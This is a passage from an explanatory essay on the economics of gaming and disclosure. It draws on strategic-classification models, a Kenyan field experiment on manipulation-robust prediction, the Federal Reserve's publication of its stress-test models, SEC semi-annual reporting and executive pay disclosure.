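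The advice to rely less on the measure assumes that the principal cares only about quality. A college might also value gaming ability if it believes that skill at preparing for tests predicts success in its courses. Under Frankel and Kartik's formula, with m = 1 and no correlation, a principal who gives gaming ability more than 38% of the weight should rely on the measure more than the data justify. An employer who profits from the extra output might also want a higher β. A government that counts the cost of gaming to its citizens has a reason to set β even lower. Reducing β from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts that cost by about a quarter.

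### Committing to a high pass mark

In the one-off test, greater precision does no harm if the principal can commit to a high enough pass mark. Si and Zhou show that the best mark to commit to is one that only good types try to reach, so if greater precision leads more types to try, those types are good too.

The table shows this for the earlier example, where types run from 5 to 15, types above 11 are good and the noise is exponential.

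| Precision ρ | Pass mark without commitment | Best committed pass mark | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| No noise (limit) | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Without noise, a principal who commits to a pass mark of 11 does as well as if she could see types directly. A type 11 would use up the whole value of approval in reaching that mark, so no bad type has a reason to try.

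To get these payoffs, she has to reject applicants she would like to approve. At ρ = 1, about 97% of the applicants who score 7 are good types who had bad luck, because bad types don't try and rarely score that high. She would gain by approving them, but if applicants expected that, bad types would start trying again.

The higher mark also hurts good applicants. At ρ = 1, a type 13 passes 92% of the time under either mark, but the disutility of his effort rises from 0.57 to 0.78. When the test is noisier, some good types give up altogether. At ρ = 0.39, the best committed mark leads those between 11 and about 11.4 to do so.

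She could instead commit to a less precise test, but Si and Zhou show that this helps her only if her choice is public. Once applicants have chosen their effort, a more precise score is always better for her, so if nobody can see which test she uses, she will pick the most precise. Applicants know this and prepare for it. If she can choose any ρ between 0.39 and 1, she earns 0.46 when her choice is public and 0.30 when it is secret. It can help her if the precise test is expensive, because applicants can then believe that she won't use it.

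Committing to a pass mark is always at least as good for the principal as committing to a level of precision. Once she can commit to a pass mark, she wants the most precise test available, so also committing to a level of precision gains her nothing.

### Blurring what the principal sees

A principal who can't commit to ignoring information can arrange not to receive it. Ball extends the linear gaming model to several features and considers an intermediary who combines them into one score. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, the intermediary shares the principal's goal and can commit to a formula, but the principal responds to the score however she likes. Si and Zhou report Ball's finding that the principal can do better seeing only the score than seeing all the separate features.

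An invented example shows how hiding the features can help. A lender has two figures for each borrower. Borrowers can't game the first, but it contains random noise with a variance of 1. The second would be exact if borrowers didn't game it. If m and the other variances are also 1 and there is no correlation, a lender who sees both figures gives the second about 2.9 times the weight of the first, and her loss is 0.205. If a credit bureau sends her only a score that gives the second figure 1.8 times the weight of the first, her loss falls to 0.193.

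She would like to rely more on the second figure, but she can't separate it from the first. If she could commit to weights of her own, her loss would be 0.188, so the score achieves about 70% of what commitment would. The bureau needs both figures to do this, because if it had only one and sent her a scaled-down version, she would scale it back up.

Scores can also give less weight to the most recent data. Frankel and Kartik cite a model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which a series of firms set prices for the same consumers. The firms learn more about those consumers from a statistic that underweights recent purchases, because consumers then have less reason to distort what they buy.

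A principal can also blur a measure by deliberately adding randomness. Perez-Richet and Skreta studied which test a principal should design when agents can pay to falsify its inputs. According to Si and Zhou, the best test includes such randomness, which discourages low types from falsifying.

Suppose that 40% of applicants are good. The principal gains 1 by approving a good applicant and loses 1 by approving a bad one. Approval is worth 1 to any applicant, and a bad one can make himself look good at a cost of 0.4.

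- **With an exact test**, there is no equilibrium in which bad applicants stay honest, because she would approve everyone who looked good and falsifying would pay. In equilibrium, two thirds of bad applicants falsify. Half of those who look good are then bad, so she gains nothing on average by approving them, and she approves 40% of them.
- **With a randomized test**, 60% of those who look good fail by lot. Falsifying then gains a bad applicant no more than it costs, so he can stay honest. Everyone who passes is good, and her payoff is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 instead of zero.

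Good applicants have a 40% chance of approval with or without the lottery, so it doesn't make them worse off. Only 29% of applicants who fail the test are good, so the principal still prefers to reject them all once she sees the results. But the lottery works only if she can't see who failed by lot. Otherwise she would approve those applicants, and bad applicants would falsify again.

A principal can also randomize the reward. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on workers with several tasks, in which randomized reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort. A school that knows inspectors will test only mathematics has reason to neglect reading. If the inspectors instead draw the subject by lot after the school year, so that nobody can learn it in advance, the school has reason to teach both.

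### Hiding the rule or publishing it

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can gain by publishing its decision rule, even if everyone then games part of it. Many firms instead keep their whole rule secret so that people won't know what to manipulate.

In their model, a firm hires applicants using two features. One is education, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented applicants to acquire. Everyone knows the firm considers it. The other is a trait that is more common among talented applicants but has no effect on their work. Applicants don't know which trait the firm uses unless it publishes the rule. If it does, anyone can acquire the trait with almost no effort, so the trait no longer signals talent.

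Here is one set of values that fits the model. The wage is 1. Talented people produce 2 and others produce nothing, and education adds 0.5 to either figure. Talented people make up 40% of applicants. 80% of talented applicants have the trait, as do 20% of the others. Education costs a talented applicant 0.5 and anyone else 1.2.

If the rule is secret, nobody studies. Talented applicants already have an 80% chance of getting the job because of the trait, so education isn't worth the cost to them. For every 100 applicants, the firm hires 32 talented people and 12 others, and makes a profit of 0.20 per applicant. If it publishes the rule, the trait no longer sets talented applicants apart, so they study. The others don't, because education costs them more than the wage. The firm hires only talented, educated people, and its profit rises to 0.60.

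The average gain, after the cost of studying, falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for talented applicants and from 0.2 to zero for the others. Wang and colleagues find that applicants usually prefer secrecy when the firm prefers publication.

The firm's gain from publishing its rule depends on how the cost of education differs between the groups. If education cost the less talented applicants 0.9 instead of 1.2, they would study too once the rule was public, and the firm could no longer tell the groups apart. It would then gain only if education raised each hire's output by more than 0.4. If publishing the rule doesn't change who studies, the firm never gains from it, and it loses if everyone studies or nobody does.

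The comparison also depends on which equilibrium applicants choose when the rule is secret. With the costs in the first example, secrecy also allows an equilibrium where only talented people study, and the firm makes 0.60 there as well. Wang and colleagues set it aside because both types of applicant prefer the equilibrium where nobody studies. A firm whose applicants already compete on education has less to gain from publishing its rule.

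Publishing the rule works in this model because it pushes good agents to improve something they can improve more easily than other agents can. Good companies in the investor model have no such choice, so publication would not bring a similar benefit there. Publishing the rule is also different from making the measure less noisy, and a principal may want to do one without the other.

### A field experiment in Kenya

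If a firm has to publish its rule, it can design one that accounts for how people will game it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as lenders in Kenya do to decide who gets a small loan. They couldn't legally make real loans, so the app paid people based on what it predicted about them.

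The researchers first measured how people used their phones without incentives. Then they paid randomly chosen participants to change one behavior at a time, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behavior was to manipulate. Text messages were very easy to change, outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard, and incoming calls were harder still. Manipulation was also twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for a person at the 10th.

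In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule used whatever best predicted income or another trait before anyone had a reason to game. The robust rule used weights chosen to predict accurately once participants gamed it as expected, like Frankel and Kartik's committed β. Some participants learned only which trait the app predicted. Others saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

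The standard rule for income took away 0.395 cents for each text sent and paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. Given the estimated costs, the average person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week and making about one more call. The robust rule relied less on texts, which were the easiest behavior to fake. It cut the penalty on texts by 73%, while adding a separate penalty on evening texts, and cut the payment for calls by only 13%.

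The table shows the typical error in payments (the root mean squared difference from what each person should have received), averaged over all the traits the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use but secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in use and published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule performed slightly worse than the standard rule on the original data, but clearly better once people knew the formula. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The published robust rule had an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, so designing for gaming removed 59% of the increase in error from publication. These estimates differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported increases of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate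 Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%.

Secrecy protected the rules because people guessed badly. Of the estimated changes in behavior, 61% went in the wrong direction when people didn't know the formula, while 75% went in the right direction when they did. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) emphasizes how much responses varied even among people who knew the formula, and warns against designing rules as if everyone responded perfectly. Björkegren and colleagues partly allow for this by including differences in people's ability to game the rules, and they tested their approach on real responses instead of simulated ones.

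But each challenge lasted only a week, and people who had seen a formula for a trait were never later given a secret rule for it. Real borrowers have longer to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

Many firms respond to gaming by re-estimating their rule whenever behavior changes. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, this made the rule swing between relying heavily on an easily gamed behavior and barely using it. The rule's squared error stayed above 1,000 in every round they report, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. They chose the simulation's values to show how badly re-estimation can fail, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a typical case.

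Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even without gaming these two rules could do little better than paying everyone the same. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how to limit gaming than about the value of phone data. It also varied what people knew about the rule but not the noise in the measures, so it doesn't test whether precision does harm.

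A principal who wants to copy the method must know what each kind of manipulation costs, and few can run an experiment like this one. A survey may partly substitute for one. In the online appendix to the published version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) derive a rule for predicting income from answers to hypothetical questions. Their model predicts an error of $3.64 for this rule if it were published, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. They didn't try the survey-based rule on participants.

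### Why the promises are hard to keep

A principal who has promised to underuse good data has a reason to break the promise each time she decides. In the linear example, she could lower her loss from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to β = 0.74 after agents had acted. If they found out and never trusted her again, her loss in every later round would be 0.318. Breaking the promise therefore lowers her loss by 0.031 once and raises it by 0.028 in each later round, so she will keep it if she values the next round at more than about 52% of this one.

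A university that admits students every year could meet that condition easily. An investor deciding about one start-up has no later rounds in which to lose the founder's trust, so she needs something like a delay she can't undo. Agents must also be able to tell whether the principal has kept her word. They can check a published pass mark against who got in, but the weight an admissions officer gave to a test score is much harder to check.

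Competition makes restraint even harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage against other banks. Suppose many small lenders use the same score, and borrowers respond to the rule that most of them follow. If all the lenders use β = 0.68, each has a loss of 0.318. A single lender that cut its β to 0.59 would hardly affect gaming, and its loss would rise to 0.330. If all of them cut β to 0.59, each would have a loss of only 0.289, but any one of them could then reduce its loss to 0.258 by returning to full use of the data.

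Lenders in this position would all benefit from restraint, but none has a reason to go first. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government or an agreement among the firms could bring about that restraint. A credit bureau that sends every lender the same less precise score might achieve this without an agreement, as long as no lender can get the underlying data elsewhere.

Noise can hurt good applicants in a way that the principal's average payoff doesn't show. In the one-off test, she does better at ρ = 0.39 than at ρ = 1, but the share of good applicants who fail rises from 8% to 20%. Two equally good people who work equally hard can get different results, and neither can do anything about it. Björkegren and colleagues chose not to randomize their rules for a related reason. In the 2020 draft, they note that randomness may make a rule harder to game but defeats a main purpose of publishing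 it, which is to let people know how they are judged.

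## What this implies for mandatory disclosure

Ekmekci and colleagues claim only that very precise disclosure rules "may end up hurting the investors". Their theorem applies when the investor can pull out often and the founder is patient. They expect similar forces to matter between voters and politicians, managers and workers, and buyers and suppliers, but they don't model those relationships.

The model fits listed companies less well. Shareholders who dislike a report can sell within seconds, but this takes no money out of the company because the shares only pass to someone else. Bad news instead hurts the company by lowering its share price, and worse news lowers it more. The company faces a yes-or-no decision mainly when it needs new money or when a lender can call in a loan.

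Povel and colleagues take the firmer view that disclosure rules reduce fraud only by making it harder to commit, though such rules may have other benefits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required fuller reports and also made chief executives personally certify the accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. In Povel and colleagues' model, only a measure like the certification can reduce fraud.

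### Five questions about a proposed rule

The models suggest what to ask before requiring people to disclose more, or allowing them to disclose less.

1. Does the rule cut noise, raise the stakes or make manipulation harder? If it only cuts noise, a regulator can at least work out how much extra manipulation would cancel the benefit. Suppose bad companies already close half the gap to good ones, and the rule raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a quarter. Investors gain nothing if bad companies respond by closing 60% of the gap.
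2. Is the decision all-or-nothing? Precision is most dangerous when users simply approve or reject.
3. How quickly can users act on what they learn? Slow decisions gave the start-up founder less reason to fake growth.
4. How patient is the discloser? Patience encouraged the founder to inflate his results. It has the opposite effect on an executive who can inflate profits, sell his shares and face punishment years afterwards.
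5. Can users commit to a rule? A regulator can write one into law. Thousands of separate investors can't agree to ignore part of a report.

### Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models

Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 models, which project the bank's capital over nine quarters. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, determines its stress capital buffer, the extra capital it has to hold. A bank with smaller projected losses can therefore pay its shareholders more.

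The Fed disclosed the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results in its first stress tests, according to a September 2025 speech it published (Federal Reserve, 2025). Since 2019 it has also described the structure of its models and their main variables. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models in full, including the equations and coefficients. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve also promised to seek public comment on the scenarios every year, and on any material change to the models before using it.

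This differs from the transparency in the investor model because it gives the banks a clearer view of the Fed's rule, like the Kenyan phone users who saw the formula that set their payments. The Fed already has the banks' data, so its view of them doesn't become less noisy. The main danger is that publication makes manipulation easier.

Suppose, for example, that a severe recession would cost a bank 8% on each of two kinds of loan, but the Fed's model predicts 10% on one and 6% on the other. A bank that can't see the model and splits its lending equally gets a projection of 8%, which is correct. If it can see the model, it can move all its lending to the second kind and get a projection of 6%, although its true losses would still be 8%. Secrecy makes the model's errors more likely to cancel out, though it doesn't correct them.

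Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected them to make their balance sheets look better for the test and take out temporary hedges that they couldn't keep in a real crisis. If many banks responded this way to the same published models, they would crowd into the same assets and be vulnerable to the same shock.

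Barr also argued that public comment would push requirements downwards. Banks have good reason to object to a model that exaggerates their losses, but none to object if it understates them. The Fed also can't take back a model once it has published it. Barr complained that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

The Federal Reserve accepted that disclosing its models could let banks arrange their portfolios to minimize the capital they need, and that risks could build up where the models are weakest. It judged that the benefits were larger. If a regulator sets requirements with a secret formula, outsiders can't tell whether the formula is sound or someone adjusted it to get a particular result. Publishing the formula lets academics and analysts find mistakes. It also helps banks predict their requirements, which may make them more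 willing to lend.

The Fed also expects disclosure to help investors judge banks better. Share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt against default tend to move when the Fed publishes test results, so investors seem to use them. It is less clear that disclosure makes banks more careful. The Fed cites a study of European tests that attributes the reduction in risk more to supervisors' scrutiny than to disclosure.

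Secrecy can do harm too. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, which the Fed also cites, Leitner and Williams (2023) model a regulator who decides whether to reveal her test. Banks game the test if she reveals it, but if she keeps it secret, they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. She can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier, though in some cases she still does better by revealing part of the test.

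The proposal also included steps to make gaming harder. The Fed would test banks' balance sheets as they stood on September 30 instead of December 31, so that banks couldn't adjust them after seeing that year's scenarios. Banks with large trading businesses also face a hypothetical market shock, applied to their holdings on a single date. Under the proposal, the Fed could choose that date from a full year instead of five months. A bank that doesn't know the date can't prepare for it the way American counties prepare for scheduled air monitoring.

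These steps protect the test against last-minute adjustments, but they don't stop a bank from building its whole business around the weak points of a model that changes slowly. The earlier balance-sheet date also makes the data three months older.

A slow-changing model is dangerous even if nobody games it. The Fed cites work by Frame and colleagues on the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies. Their regulator published its model but didn't update it as the mortgage market changed, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. The government had to take control of both companies in 2008.

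The Fed's stress test no longer has a pass mark. Until 2020, the Fed could reject a bank's plans to pay dividends if its projected capital fell too low. Now a bank's required capital buffer rises gradually with its projected losses, so hiding a given loss helps the bank about as much whether those losses are large or small, as long as its required buffer is above the minimum. But banks take the test repeatedly and can use what they learn about the Fed's models for years.

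The Fed's promise to consult before changing a model is a form of commitment, but it may not help. Commitment helped in the linear gaming model because the principal chose her rule with gaming in mind. The Fed would do the equivalent by assuming larger losses wherever banks could easily exploit its model. Barr thought it was doing the reverse. By his account, its new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to $115 billion of capital.

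The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new model relied on the banking industry's own estimates, which banks would have reason to make more optimistic.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models before calculating new buffers. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again. He had warned that consultation would make the tests stagnate, and he said this was already happening because the frozen buffers were out of date.

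The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the reforms on September 30, 2026, by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules were much like the proposals, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks with large trading businesses will now face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This makes it harder for a bank to pass the stress test by hedging against a single shock.

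From 2028, each bank's buffer will also depend on the average of its last two test results. This part of the reform is the most like a cut in noise. Each year the newest result replaces the one from two years before, and each result in the average has a weight of one half. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in a bank's buffer is therefore half as large as before, which matches the 50% reduction in volatility that the Fed expects.

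Averaging stress-test results over two years doesn't obviously encourage gaming, because a trick that improves one year's result lowers the buffer by half as much but for twice as long. Averaging does slow the response to a real change in risk. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that it makes requirements less volatile without making banks less fragile.

No bank has yet had its buffer set under the new system, so there is no direct evidence on how much gaming it will cause. The Fed could look for gaming by checking whether banks shift lending towards assets for which the published models predict small losses, and whether those assets then lose more than predicted.

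### Reporting twice a year instead of four times

American listed companies have had to report results every quarter since 1970. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them report every six months instead. In late November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described this as a proposal, and argued that the proposal overstated the benefits of less frequent reporting and understated the harm.

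The change would affect how often investors get information, which is different from how precise each report is. For the start-up with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5 a year, the ratio is 0.75 for three months of results and 1.06 for six, because noise accumulates with the square root of time. If an investor thinks good and bad companies are equally likely, and nobody manipulates the figures, she would misjudge 35% of companies after one quarterly report and 30% after either two quarterly reports or one half-yearly report.

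If a company's quality doesn't change, an investor who gets half-yearly reports knows as much about it by the middle of the year as one who gets quarterly reports. But she has to wait three months longer for the first quarter's information, and that delay matters more if the company can deteriorate quickly. Less precise reports would leave her knowing less at the end of the year as well.

Reporting frequency also affects how much a manager gains from small manipulations. Bringing forward one week's sales from the next period raises a quarter's sales by about 8%, but a half-year's by only 4%. A manager who reports quarterly also faces this temptation four times a year instead of twice. But under half-yearly reporting, a large fraud can grow for six months before outsiders see any figures.

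The investor model's finding that slower decisions can help does not justify half-yearly reports. In the running example, the investor benefits from delay only if she has fewer than one chance to stop every two years. If each report were one chance to stop, moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would still leave her with two a year. Investors can also act on other news between reports, so less frequent reports do not necessarily mean fewer chances to stop.

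Supporters of half-yearly reporting also argue that quarterly deadlines make managers sacrifice long-term investment to meet short-term targets. The best evidence for this comes from American companies that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that these companies then cut investment substantially compared with similar companies whose reporting hadn't changed.

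Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) studied much the same period and found in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* that companies that reported more often could raise money from shareholders more cheaply. The two results are compatible, because more frequent reports may reassure investors, which makes it cheaper for a company to raise money, and still distort managers' decisions, so that the company uses the money less well.

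Britain required companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found no material effect on investment when the requirement began. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped publishing the updates by the end of 2015. The companies that stopped did not invest more than the others, and fewer analysts followed them.

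The British updates could be mostly descriptive and didn't have to include full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American quarterly reports do. The American study found a larger effect, but companies and stock markets were very different in the period it covered. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that half-yearly reporting would greatly increase investment today, but they don't rule out some benefit.

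The SEC would let each company choose whether to keep reporting quarterly or report less often. Bar-Hava (2026), in *The SEC wants companies to report less. Who will demand better accounting?*, asks which companies would choose to report less. If only companies with something to hide did so, investors would treat the choice as bad news, and most companies would keep reporting quarterly. But a small, honest company might also report less to save money. Investors couldn't easily tell the two kinds of company apart, so some with something to hide could go undetected.

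A company's choice of how often to report also affects investors in other companies, who can use its results to work out how much of a rival's growth came from rising demand across the industry. If it reports half as often, its rivals' results become noisier. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, similarly warns that more reporting options may leave the market less standardized.

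The campaign group Keep It Quarterly, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them against the SEC's proposal, and expected the SEC to go ahead anyway. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts expect wider information gaps and higher costs. The number of comments shows how unpopular the change is, but doesn't show what its effects would be.

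The manipulation theorem gives little support to the SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting, because it concerns the noise in reports, and a half-yearly report is no noisier than two quarterly ones added together. The case for the proposal has to rest on the cost of preparing reports and on short-termism.

### Revealing what managers and advisers are paid

A rule can also make people disclose their incentives. In 2006 the SEC required American companies to explain executives' pay in much more detail. This may help investors interpret the accounts, because they can guess how strongly a manager wants to inflate profits, and can discount the reported figures accordingly.

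The linear gaming model shows how this could work. A manager's γ now stands for how much he inflates profits for a given reward, and it depends partly on his pay. If investors know nothing about γ, then with the values used before, reported profits explain 68% of the variation in companies' quality. If pay disclosure reveals half of the variation in γ, investors can subtract that part of the inflation, and the adjusted figures explain 77% in the new equilibrium. Managers inflate profits more than before because investors trust the adjusted figures more, but investors still learn more.

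Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2018) tested this idea in *Uncertainty About Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*. The 2006 rules took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial years ended, so the researchers could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. After the rules took effect, share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in reported profits. The effect was larger at companies where the rules made the most difference.

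That reaction corresponds to β, the weight investors give to the measure, which rises from 0.68 to 0.77 in the example. The study therefore supports the view that investors trusted profits more once they understood managers' motives. Investors can be wrong to trust a figure, so the evidence of learning would be stronger if reported profits had also become better at predicting later performance.

Revealing motives doesn't always help. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller, such as a financial adviser on commission, who can withhold information about a product from a client but can't lie. In the main version of the model, the adviser commits in advance to a rule about what he will reveal. If the client doesn't know the adviser's commission, the adviser has a reason to share some information, because he can use it to steer the client towards products that pay him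 more.

In an example with invented numbers, a fund is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing to the client. The adviser earns a commission of 5 on some funds and 1 on others, unrelated to the fund's value. The client always buys a fund he knows is worth 1, never buys one he knows is worthless, and buys 60% of the time if he thinks the two values are equally likely.

If the commission is hidden, the adviser earns the most by revealing good news about high-commission funds and bad news about low-commission ones, and otherwise saying nothing. Silence could then mean either a bad fund with a high commission or a good fund with a low one, so the client still thinks the fund is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser earns 2.15 on average, and the client learns the truth half the time.

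If the client can see the commission, this steering no longer works, because the client interprets silence separately for each kind of fund. The adviser sells a fund 60% of the time if he reveals nothing about it and 50% of the time if he reveals everything, so he reveals nothing about any fund. The client then knows the adviser's motive but learns nothing about the funds.

The result depends on how clients respond. If an uncertain client bought only 40% of the time, the adviser would reveal everything once his commission was public. Onuchic shows more generally that revealing the commission makes the adviser less informative if, as the client becomes more optimistic, the chance of a sale rises quickly at first and then levels off. Revealing it makes the adviser more informative if that chance rises faster and faster.

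The effect of revealing an adviser's motives also depends on whether he can commit in advance to what he will disclose. An adviser who decides what to say after seeing the facts can't stick to a policy of silence. If the client knows that the adviser wants the sale, the client takes silence as bad news, so the adviser has to speak up whenever the news is good. In this case, revealing his motives always makes him pass on more of what he knows. But he may do less research, because he gains less from knowing which funds are good.

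Companies differ from these advisers because they have to publish profits whether the news is good or bad. Pay disclosure can't lead a manager to withhold the profit figure, so investors can understand his motives and still see the figure. The risk of withholding is greater when advice is voluntary, so a regulator who makes advisers reveal their commissions may also need to make them reveal what they know about the product.

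### What disclosure does for other people

The investor model leaves out most of the people who use company reports. Small investors can't pay for their own research, and they lose money when they trade with someone who knows more. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90, and one trader in five knows which. A dealer who can't tell who is informed has to sell at $102 and buy at $98 to break even on average. An uninformed investor who buys and later sells at those prices loses $4. If a public report narrows the possible values to $105 and $95, the loss falls to $2.

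The benefit arises even when no one is deciding whether to fund the company, because disclosure reduces the information advantage of insiders and large investors and makes shares easier to trade. Investors may then accept a lower return, which makes it cheaper for companies to raise money.

Evidence from the United States suggests that investors value such rules. In 1964 Congress extended disclosure requirements to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the companies most affected with listed companies that already had to comply. From when the new rules were first proposed until they took effect, the affected companies' shares outperformed those of the listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%.

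A later reform, begun in 1999, required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small companies, to file regular reports. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that many smaller companies left for a less regulated market instead. But shares in companies that had already been filing reports became easier to trade even though their own obligations hadn't changed, so disclosure by one company can evidently help investors in another.

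Employees, suppliers and lenders also use accounts, and voters need information about public bodies even if they can't act on it for years. The Fed's case for publishing its stress-test models rests partly on this kind of accountability. A bank whose capital depends on a formula has a claim to know it, even if revealing it makes the test somewhat worse at measuring risk. The models of manipulation measure only how well the principal decides, so they can't show how much weight that claim deserves.

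The theorem doesn't imply that less disclosure is generally better, even for the principal. In the running example, the investor gains if a regulator lowers ψ from 1.5 to 0.9, but a cut to 0.5 leaves her slightly worse off than at 1.5. A regulator who doesn't know founders' costs or patience can't tell how far to lower ψ.

Cutting disclosure can also make manipulation easier, because investors use one figure to check another. For example, if a rule had let WeWork leave its spending out of its prospectus, the company could have spent money to raise its growth without investors noticing. A regulator worried about manipulation should therefore keep requiring the figures that reveal it, even if she drops others.
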